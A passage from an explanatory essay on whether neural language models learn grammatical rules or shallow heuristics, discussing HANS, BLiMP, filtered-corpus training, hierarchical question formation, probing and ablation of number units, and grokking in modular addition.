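| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

If a heuristic has an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with tens of thousands of questions is likely to include some that the heuristic gets wrong. But it still scores 99.99%, which is 0.01 percentage points below a perfect rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for 50,000 questions is 0.6 percentage points, sixty times that difference.

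The individual answers are much more informative than the average. Suppose the questions have two options and a model gives the answer opposite to its own rule on a random 1% of them. On a question where the heuristic and the correct rule disagree, a model with the correct rule is right 99% of the time and a model with the heuristic 1% of the time. If a test of 50,000 contains five such questions and the model gets them all right, the likelihood ratio in favour of the correct rule is

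99⁵ ≈ 10¹⁰.

Five of a model's answers can be enough to settle whether it relies on a particular shallow heuristic, even if its average score over 50,000 examples leaves the question open. But researchers must already have that heuristic in mind to know which five to look at.

In MNLI's training data, 261 of 392,702 pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so *d* is about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, the development set should contain six or seven such pairs. A BERT run that got them all wrong would lose only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, while the best and worst of the 100 runs differed by 1.2 points. In HANS, half the pairs contradict the heuristic they test, so *d* is 1/2 and reliance on the heuristic is easy to see.

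Individual errors can reveal a heuristic even in an ordinary test. Among the 526 sentence pairs that all 100 runs of BERT got wrong, McCoy and colleagues found several in which the sentences share many words but the first doesn't entail the second. In one pair, a man leaves his horse, Whitebelly, and borrows another, Gray Cloud, and the second sentence swaps the two names.

Answers marked wrong can also be defensible. Madaan and colleagues inspected 40 MNLI answers from Llama 3.1 405B that differed from the official ones, and in every case the right answer was open to interpretation. A model's true failure rate may therefore be lower than its measured one, and a few dubious official answers can easily hide the effect of a rare shortcut or be mistaken for it.

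### Grue and equal test scores

If *d* is zero, no random test will help, however large. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a famous example in the 1950s. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

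Suppose a similar rule makes verbs agree with the subject in sentences of up to 100 words, and with the most recent noun in longer ones. If the training and test data contain no sentence longer than 100 words, this rule gets the same score as the ordinary one. So although every heuristic fails on some English sentences, this one fails on none from the distribution that supplied the test.

Researchers can also create such cases on purpose. In one experiment from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the training data contained a signal that always matched the right answer, and models often followed the signal even after the researchers removed this correlation.

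Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain the problem mathematically. A common measure of how well a model's distribution *q* matches the true distribution *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts *x*. Texts that never occur have *p*(*x*) = 0 and add nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore both reach the minimum of zero and still continue an impossible opening in completely different ways. Reizinger and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because even unlimited data from *p* would not identify one model as correct.

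They demonstrated it with strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. An opening such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two *b*s. A transformer trained in the ordinary way satisfied the first rule for 43.7% of such openings, averaged over 20 runs. They also trained two more models with extra examples designed to encourage or discourage this behaviour. All three types of model had the same minimal test loss but followed the first rule at very different rates on these openings.

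In real text, unusual openings are more often very rare than impossible. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for rare openings. Two models can have arbitrarily close distributions even though only one of them can learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

One hypothesis can be more believable than another that fits the same evidence equally well. Goodman favoured "green" over "grue" because "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. In neural networks, inductive bias plays a similar role. It is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the test loss did not favour either behaviour. Any argument for the ordinary verb rule over its 100-word variant must also rely on this kind of preference. The 100 runs of BERT suggest that the preference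 can be weak, because small differences in training changed what the network learned.

### When heuristics add up to a grammar

Even if every heuristic failed somewhere in the test, a model that combined several might not. In the table of verb problems at the start, the most-recent-noun rule failed on "The keys to the cabinet" and the first-noun rule on "Next to the cabinet the keys". Consider a rule with two steps:

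1. Ignore any noun that belongs to a phrase beginning with a preposition, such as "to the cabinet".
2. Agree with the most recent noun that remains.

This rule gives "are" for all four beginnings, just as the induced grammar does. It fails on "The keys that the man bought", where it selects "man". A third step could tell the model to ignore nouns in clauses that begin with "that", but the rule would still fail on "The keys the man bought". Each repair brings the list of steps closer to a description of what a subject is.

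A network can also combine heuristics by a vote, as some networks that do arithmetic seem to do. If 101 heuristics are each right two thirds of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. This gain depends heavily on the errors being independent. The three heuristics in HANS all wrongly predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept", so a vote among them would not help.

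One response is to treat the difference between heuristics and real understanding as a matter of degree. On this view, a learner first stores individual cases, then finds crude rules, and later replaces them with rules that apply more widely. Any system with limited time and memory will rely on heuristics to some extent, and what matters is how widely they apply. The model of Favero and colleagues that learned only the rules for neighbouring symbols fits this view.

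The continuum is plausible as an account of learning, but it makes the stronger claim harder to state. If a rule that handles every English subject still counts as a heuristic, no test could show that a model uses anything else. The continuum can also obscure how a list of repairs differs from a grammar. English allows clauses inside clauses, as in "The keys that the man who lives upstairs bought". A list of repairs may need a new entry for each additional layer, while a grammar applies the same rule again.

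### Making "shallow" testable

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by dividing a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in later use it does not. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

This definition compares two distributions, so a held-out test from the training distribution cannot reveal a shortcut by itself. The definition also fits language imperfectly. Looking only for the word "not" to decide whether one sentence contradicts another is one of the best-known shortcuts. But if the sentences' meanings fully determine the answer, "not" adds no information beyond those meanings, even in training, so the definition does not count this as a shortcut.

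One can also define a class of heuristics by the information they may use, then work out the best score any of them could get. One such class is heuristics that ignore word order. "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The doctor danced", but "The actor near the doctor danced" does not. The two questions contain exactly the same words, so a model that ignores order must give both the same answer and get one wrong. On a test made up of such pairs, it scores exactly 50%, however many heuristics it combines. A score of 90% on a large test of this kind would rule out the whole class, much as a score well above guessing rules out the lookup table.

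The same method works for verb agreement. "The key to the old cabinet in the hall" and "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall" end in the same seven words but need different verbs. A model that used only the last seven words could get at most half of such matched questions right.

An ordinary benchmark gives a much less certain comparison. DA got 72% on MNLI without using word order, so a higher score suggests that a network uses something more. But BERT scored 84% and still treated most reordered sentences in HANS as entailed. A network can therefore beat a shallow model on average and still follow the shallow rule in cases where that rule gives the wrong answer.

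## Behaviour that separates a learned grammar from a shortcut

Saying that a model has learned a grammar can mean either that its answers agree with the grammar's rules or that it uses those rules to produce its answers. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) drew this distinction for human speakers in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different systems of rules, one old-fashioned and based on Latin grammar, the other more streamlined. The two systems allow exactly the same sentences, and in the end all the boys sound alike. In Quine's terms, both systems *fit* all the boys' behaviour, because both describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned it.

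Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so no system of rules guides most native speakers. Noam Chomsky and other generative linguists believe that native speakers follow one particular system without being able to state it. Quine asked what evidence could support this. If two systems allow the same sentences, speakers' judgements about which sentences are correct can't show which system they follow, so Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers would accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered the criticism, but disagrees with that consensus.

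A high held-out score is evidence of a language model's fit on one distribution, but an induced grammar would have to guide the model in Chomsky's sense. Held-out success does support the weaker claim that the model is not a lookup table. Quine quotes the linguist Paul Postal making the same point about people, who know their language and "have not learned each of its sentences separately". Quine thought this too uncontroversial to count as a claim.

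Most shortcuts are easier to rule out than Quine's equivalent systems, because they give different answers from the grammar on some sentences. The usual test is to give the model such sentences and see whether its answers match the grammar or the shortcut, as HANS does for entailment.

### Minimal pairs and nonsense sentences

A model that has learned some grammar can still give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model could still get this pair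 right by always giving "are" the higher probability, so careful tests also include the pair with "key", where "is" is correct.

A model can sometimes use meaning to choose the right verb in a minimal pair. After "The dogs near the tree", it might prefer "bark" to "barks" because "dogs bark" is a common phrase, without identifying which noun is the subject. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by testing networks on nonsense sentences. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, then compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. One English test sentence was "I realize the wars on which I should revise your hunt understand". The subject of the last verb is "wars", so "understand" is right, although the nearest noun is the singular "hunt".

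In all four languages, the networks scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Baroni reports that the lowest score was 74%, in English. In Italian, the network got 85.5% of the pairs right, compared with 88.4% for people on the same test. If we assume that every answer was either correct or a random guess, the English network answered 48% of the pairs without guessing, the Italian network 71%, and the Italian speakers 77%. Gulordava and colleagues conclude that the results support the view that such networks acquire "deeper grammatical competence".

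The results count against any model that relies on familiar phrases or typical meanings. For example, an exemplar model that compares sentences by their words would have few stored sentences that resemble the test sentences. But nonsense sentences keep normal word order, and Baroni notes the objection that a network could apply the number of the first noun to every later verb. That rule gives the right answer for the sentence about wars. Baroni answers this objection with experiments that switch off units inside the network. Answering it with behavioural evidence would require sentences such as "Next to the chairs the colourless idea with the cabinets sleeps furiously". The subject, "idea", is singular, while the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, so a network that copied the number of either one would produce "sleep".

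### Removing a construction from the training text

A nonsense sentence is new, but its construction may be common in the training data. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues tested models on constructions that they had removed from the training text. One of these was a subject that contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The researchers used an automatic parser to find and delete every sentence with such a subject, 18.5% of the total. They then trained new models on the rest and checked whether the models preferred "doesn't" to "don't".

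The remaining text still showed verbs agreeing with simpler subjects, and it still contained prepositional phrases attached to objects. A model could get the answer right by combining what it had learned from each. Patil and colleagues call such examples indirect evidence.

They made 15 filtered versions of a collection of Wikipedia text. The filters covered verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, passives, quantifiers, the choice between "this" and "these", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. They trained five transformers and five LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on each version and on the unfiltered text, for a total of 160 models with about 67 or 68 million parameters each. The test questions came from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. The table shows how much three of the filters changed accuracy on the matching tests, in percentage points.

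| Removed from training | Example of a test pair | Sentences removed | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | "A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear" | 18.5% | −23.2 | −7.9 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | "Only / Even Bill would ever complain" | 0.09% | −6.9 | −29.3 |
| The nouns in the test, when used as subjects | "The dress / dresses crumples" | 11.3% | −3.8 | −6.4 |
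| Average over all 15 filters | | | −5.4 | −4.6 |

On tests of the constructions filtered out of their training text, the transformers averaged 68.8% and the LSTMs 66.7%. Adding back the average losses from filtering gives about 73% and 72% for models trained on unfiltered text. If those models had depended entirely on direct examples, removing the examples should have lowered their scores to the 50% expected from guessing, a loss of more than 20 points. The models trained on filtered text instead kept roughly three quarters or more of the advantage over guessing.

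Some losses were much larger than the average. Fewer than one sentence in a thousand had "ever" or a similar word after "only", but without those sentences the transformers lost 29 points, so direct examples clearly mattered there. Even where the answers stayed right, the models usually preferred the correct sentence by a smaller difference in probability.

Patil and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the models' success. Their evidence is stronger than an ordinary held-out score, because the models had no examples of the construction to memorise, apart from any that the parser missed. But a model can also apply a shortcut to a new construction. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the first noun is the subject, so a model that had learned to make the verb agree with the first noun would also choose "doesn't".

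This weakness affects all the subject–verb agreement tests in BLiMP. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, found that the subject is next to the verb in two thirds of the sentences. In the other third, another noun intervenes, but the verb still agrees with the first noun. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would therefore get a perfect score. Futrell and Mahowald also acknowledge that a simple *n*-gram model does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural network.

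The filter on particular nouns gives better evidence of grammatical categories. After the filter removed every sentence with "dress" or "dresses" as its subject, a model could learn that "dresses" is plural from other contexts only, such as "these dresses", and then had to use that information to choose a verb. Both types of model lost only a few points, which suggests that what they learned about a noun's number in one context carried over to another.

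### Two rules for forming questions

Researchers can also train a model on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on examples where the rules disagree. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) used five tasks of this kind. In the best-known task, a model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. This task comes close to the evidence Quine wanted, because it concerns which transformations a speaker makes.

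The training examples include "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They disagree about "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

- **Linear rule.** The first auxiliary is "doesn't". Moving it gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical.
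- **Hierarchical rule.** The words "who doesn't sing" form a clause that describes the walrus. The main clause is "My walrus does move", and its auxiliary is "does". Moving that gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

The training set had 50,000 questions, all consistent with both rules. In another 50,000 examples, the model only had to repeat a statement. Some of these statements had a clause after the subject, as in the second walrus sentence, but the training data never showed how to turn such a statement into a question.

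Ahuja and colleagues tested models on 1,000 examples from the same distribution as the training data, and on 10,000 examples where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. For questions, they scored the first word, which is one of four auxiliaries, so picking at random would score 25%. A model with the linear rule gets 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, while a model with the hierarchical rule gets 100% on both.

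Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from random weights with five different objectives. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on the first test, but only those trained on language modelling did consistently well on the second. These models had to predict every word of the statement and the question, and they averaged about 76% on English questions. Models that had to predict only the question, or only its first word, often failed. The researchers also tried other network sizes, but the best average from any other objective was 60%. Three of the five runs behind that average were perfect, so the other two must have got almost everything wrong.

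The rule a model uses can also change during training. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers reach perfect accuracy on the i.i.d. test long before they start to form questions by the hierarchical rule, and that their i.i.d. score stays at 100% throughout the change.

### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether a network contained both rules at once by switching off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, while leaving the weights unchanged. The network had completed 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps and scored 30% on the second test.

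They first looked for a smaller set of heads that preserved performance on the training data. This removed about 80% of the heads, and the score on the second test fell from 30% to 23%. They then used 100 examples from the second test to find heads that gave hierarchical answers, and the remaining network scored 100% on that test. Finally, they searched for heads that did well on the training data but badly on those 100 examples. The resulting network scored 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, as the linear rule would.

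When Ahuja and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with random weights, accuracy never rose above the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the searches did not create the behaviour they found, though a search given the right answers could in principle do so. Both parts persisted through the rest of training, even as the complete network came to follow the hierarchical rule. The linear part disappeared when the researchers added training examples that only the hierarchical rule fitted.

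So there may be no single answer to which rule a network has learned. Some networks also don't divide neatly into two parts. In networks with only one attention head per layer, the searches generally found neither part, although the complete networks averaged about 70% on the second test.

### Why a grammar can be simpler than a list

Ahuja and colleagues also tried to explain why a transformer would prefer the hierarchical rule when the training data fit both. They used a simpler task, choosing the verb in sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims", and compared four grammars by Bayes' rule:

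P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar).

The prior, the last term, is higher for shorter grammars. The likelihood, the term before it, measures how well a grammar fits the data, and is lower for a grammar that spreads probability over many sentences that never occur. The data were 120 sentence patterns, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The table gives natural logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

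| Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: the verb agrees with its subject | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear: the verb agrees with the most recent noun | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of all 120 patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The list fits best. It gives each of the 120 patterns a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. But it needs a separate rule for every pattern, which makes its prior extremely low. The hierarchical grammar fits a little less well but is much shorter, because it can use the same rule for a noun phrase in several places. The sum of its log prior and log likelihood is 229 higher than the linear grammar's, which makes it e²²⁹, or about 10⁹⁹, times more probable.

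With only 12 patterns, the grammar that lets any category follow any other came first instead, because there was too little structure to justify a detailed one. Transformers behaved similarly. When the two rules disagreed, those trained on sentences made from the 120 patterns chose the right verb almost every time, while those trained on the 12 patterns did so about half the time.

This calculation helps explain why a learner biased towards simplicity would not just memorise. Even the list in the table generalises more than a lookup table would, because it stores patterns of categories and can accept new words in an old pattern. A list of the 50,000 training sentences would be far longer.

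The exact figures depend on how one measures simplicity. The ranking stayed the same under 49 versions of the prior, but using a program to shorten the hierarchical and linear grammars reduced the gap between them from 229 to 67. The researchers describe the match between the calculation and the transformers as a correlation, which doesn't show that a transformer contains the winning grammar or compares grammars during training.

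### The effect of training data

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) traced the choice between the two question rules to the statements the models learned to repeat. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait".

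Qin and colleagues kept the question examples the same and changed the statements. They trained 50 models on each version of the data, each with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. Every model scored 100% on the i.i.d. test. None of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, but the models strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded.

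The statements never showed how to form a question, so their effect must have been indirect. Qin and colleagues attribute it to the demands of predicting the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is close to its verb, so the model needs only a few recent words. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb and has a verb of its own, so the model has to keep track of two subjects and their verbs. A tree of phrases does this more efficiently than a separate rule for each distance.

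A similar effect appeared when models changed past-tense sentences into the present, which requires choosing between singular and plural verbs. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, like "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", most models scored below chance on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50%, most models learned to handle both kinds.

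Mixed data made the outcome less predictable. Some models settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on questions where the rules disagreed. Other models' scores on these questions swung between high and low as training continued, although their i.i.d. accuracy stayed steady.

The results also depended on the variety of sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures from the training data but failed on others. Qin and colleagues call this memorisation, though the models had memorised structures rather than whole sentences. With between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

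In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for twice as long. When they raised the share of statements that favour the hierarchical rule to 10%, average accuracy on the questions that separate the rules jumped from near zero to about 80%. But few individual models scored close to the group average. Some scored about 0% and the others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some models still learned the linear one.

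Network size also affected the pattern. At a share of 90%, most models with three layers scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore mean that every model answers 70% of the questions correctly, or that 70% of the models answer every question correctly and the rest answer none correctly. Researchers who train only one model can't tell which is the case.

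The 100 runs of BERT with similar MNLI scores also differed on HANS, but in question formation the difference can be complete. If a linear model and a hierarchical model both follow their rules without error, no number of questions like those in training would distinguish them, but a single question about a walrus who doesn't sing would.

When no such question is available, knowledge of the training data can still make one rule more probable. If a model scores 100% on the i.i.d. test and saw no centre-embedded statements in training, it is more likely to have learned the linear rule, because all 50 models trained that way failed to learn the hierarchical one. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni in which transformers inferred a hierarchical rule from ambiguous data and convolutional networks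 inferred a linear one.

These experiments used small models and artificial sentences. Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 72 words, and they warn that their findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. Ordinary English contains plenty of centre-embedded sentences and far more than 50 structures, so there is some reason to expect hierarchical rules in models trained on it. But it also contains a lot of right-branching text, and the mixture could have effects that these experiments don't predict.

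### Objections from generative linguists

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Several generative linguists replied, and part of their criticism concerns what grammar tests show about the models.

Kodner and colleagues object that a high score shows knowledge of grammar only if a model without that knowledge would fail. Their main counterexample is the first-noun rule. They think researchers should presume that models are using shortcuts until there is good evidence otherwise, because neural networks have so often relied on unintended clues. They accept that the existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a model used it. Their criticism is convincing for BLiMP's agreement tests but less convincing for question formation, where the hierarchical rule and its best-known alternative give opposite answers.

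Kodner and colleagues also raise the more general objection, familiar from Blockhead, that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists already infer people's knowledge of grammar from behaviour, mostly from judgements about which sentences are acceptable, and see no reason why the same method shouldn't work for neural networks. It is fair to ask for equal standards, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because Quine had raised the same problem about human speakers.

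*Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) gives an example of a rule that models had failed to learn. English allows "the book that Ann bought and that Ben read", where both clauses lack an object, but not "the book that Ann bought and that Ben read the letter", where only the first does. Katzir reports that ChatGPT, running GPT-4 in April 2023, judged the ungrammatical version better in a pair of this kind, and that four earlier models had also failed on the construction.

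This is evidence that those models lacked one rule of English, though they could still have learned others, such as verb agreement. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Katzir argues that a later model's success would not affect the main point, that children learn the rule from far less text. That argument is about whether models resemble people and does not settle which rules a model uses.

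Katzir also objects that language models can't separate what is grammatical from what is likely. In one example, ChatGPT continued a sentence with the common but ungrammatical "are" instead of the correct "destroys", which is much rarer. Minimal pairs partly answer this objection by reducing the difference in frequency. Comparing "destroy" with "destroys", for example, would be a fairer test of agreement. On controlled pairs of verb forms, Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 preferred the right form in all but a few cases. Its probabilities therefore contain information about grammar, even though they don't show whether any single sentence is grammatical.

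A last objection is that the Italian network and people could make errors for different reasons, even though they scored similarly (85.5% and 88.4%) in the experiment by Gulordava and colleagues. Generative linguists distinguish competence, which is what speakers know, from performance, which is how well they use it on a given occasion. People who make an agreement mistake often correct it when they reread the sentence. Katzir argues that a language model's mistakes, including those in this experiment, always come from flawed knowledge.

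The pruning experiment makes the claim about models less certain. The complete network scored 30% on questions where the rules give different answers, but it answered them all correctly once the researchers switched off some of its attention heads. The complete network therefore already contained what it needed to form the right questions, even though it usually got them wrong. It did not correct itself, though, as a person might on rereading a sentence, and the researchers needed 100 correct answers to find which heads to keep.

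## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can reach the same answers by different steps. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that copies the number of the first noun and a model that follows the grammar both predict "are". The first only has to store "plural", while the second also needs an internal state that records that the subject's verb is still to come. Researchers can look for such a state because they can read and change every value that a network computes.

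### Probing and intervention

Every unit in a network produces a number, called its activation, for each word the network processes. In probing, researchers record these activations for many sentences and train a second, simple model to predict a property of each sentence from its activations, such as whether the subject is plural. If this probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might recover a sentence's length from a network whose answers don't depend on length.

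In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the network is running and see how this affects its output. They can set a unit to zero (ablation) or give it the activation it had for a different input (activation patching). If ablating a unit ruins the network's plural verbs but not its singular verbs, the unit helps to produce plural verbs. A probe can't by itself show that a unit has this kind of causal role.

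Interventions can also give misleading results. If several units do the same job, removing one may change little. Setting a unit to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers usually compare the damage with the damage from removing other units at random.

### Number units in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used both methods on the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had tested with nonsense sentences. They ablated its 1,300 units, which are split across two layers, one at a time and checked whether the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score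 50%.

| Test sentences | Complete network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet ..." | 92.0 | 48.0 | fell by less than 10 points |
| "The boy near the cars greets ..." | 87.2 | fell by less than 10 points | 54.2 |
| Natural sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues | 93.9 | 75.3 | fell by less than 10 points |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce the network's accuracy to about chance on the hardest sentences.

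Each unit in this type of network has a memory cell, which it updates at every word:

new content = (forget gate × old content) + (input gate × candidate content).

Both gates take values between 0 and 1. When the forget gate is 1, the cell keeps everything, despite the gate's name. To carry the grammatical number of "boys" past "car", a unit needs a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 until the verb arrives, so the gates need information about when the verb is due.

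To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict how many phrases were still open at each word, using examples in which this number did not simply rise with the word's position in the sentence. The probe worked well, and one of the units it relied on most was unit 1150, which stays active from the subject to its verb and then drops sharply, even if a clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, and they are exceptionally strong compared with the other connections to those gates. While unit 1150 is active, new nouns therefore do not change what the number units have stored.

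A rule that copies the first noun's number to every later verb would not need a unit like this. Baroni, who took part in the study, sees the circuit as evidence of genuine grammatical processing. That seems right for what happens between the subject and the verb. But in all the sentences written for the ablation tests, the subject is also the first noun, so the network might still identify the subject by position and use structure only to determine how long to store its number.

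The same network also contained a shortcut, in which ten other units carried the number of the most recent noun. Removing them hurt performance on easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that units 776 and 988 were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suspect that the most-recent-noun units interfered. The transformer that Ahuja and colleagues pruned also contained two competing rules.

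### Transformers trained on a known grammar

The "true" structure of an English sentence is itself a linguist's theory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing their own grammars. Each grammar starts from a root symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, six times, so a string can be up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols long. The hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

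In one study, researchers trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a grammar, without ever showing them the strings' parse trees. They then gave the models the first 50 symbols of new strings. The chance that any of these openings had occurred in training was negligible, so a table of stored strings could not have completed them correctly. Yet most completions from the better designs obeyed the grammar to the end.

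A probe then tested whether the tree could be recovered by predicting, for each visible symbol, which symbol it came from at each level of the grammar. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the hardest grammar, in percent, from the level just above the visible string to the level just below the root.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
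| GPT with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in missing symbols | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT with random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The bottom row, a network with random weights, is the most useful control. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input and the probe itself learns from labelled examples, so the probe can score well anyway. On one of the easier grammars, the probe scored 92.8% at level 2 on the random network, against 100% on the trained one. Without this comparison, 92.8% would have looked like strong evidence that a network had learned the grammar.

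Allen-Zhu and Li also looked at which positions the attention heads draw information from. After they subtracted the effect of distance, symbols at the end of one phrase attended most to the nearest ends of other phrases. This resembles dynamic programming, a textbook parsing method that works out short stretches first, then joins them into longer ones. They conclude that the models use something like this method.

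The second row of the table makes this less certain. In that network, attention is a fixed average over earlier symbols, so it cannot single out the ends of phrases, but the probe recovers the tree just as well. The network was worse than the best networks at completing strings. The experiment shows that training a network to predict the next symbol can produce activations that contain information about the correct tree. One would have to alter the stored phrase symbols and see whether the continuation changed to match to find out whether the network relies on that information.

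### Modular addition

The most complete explanation of a trained network is for one that does a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the remaining 8,940 or so.

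The network eventually got nearly all the new sums right. A lookup table would have got 1 in 113 right. Even a table that treated 20 + 100 and 100 + 20 as the same sum would have got only about 31% right, because the training data contained the reversed version of a test sum about 30% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency *k*, it represents *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them by a formula from school trigonometry:

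cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

In practice, one frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. For 100 + 20, where the right answer is 7, frequency 14 gives 7 a score of 1 but gives 15 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives 15 a score of −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all five.

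The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the network. When they replaced its outputs with a weighted sum of these cosines, the test loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so their simplified version of the algorithm worked better than the network itself. When they instead removed the part of the network's activity that carries the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

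This network memorised its training sums before it generalised. It soon got all of them right but did badly on new sums, then improved suddenly on the new ones after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern known as grokking. But the change inside the network was gradual. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy on new sums stayed low, while removing the five frequencies harmed performance on the training sums more and more. The general method was therefore already forming while the test score was poor, so a low held-out score doesn't establish pure memorisation.

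### Arithmetic in language models

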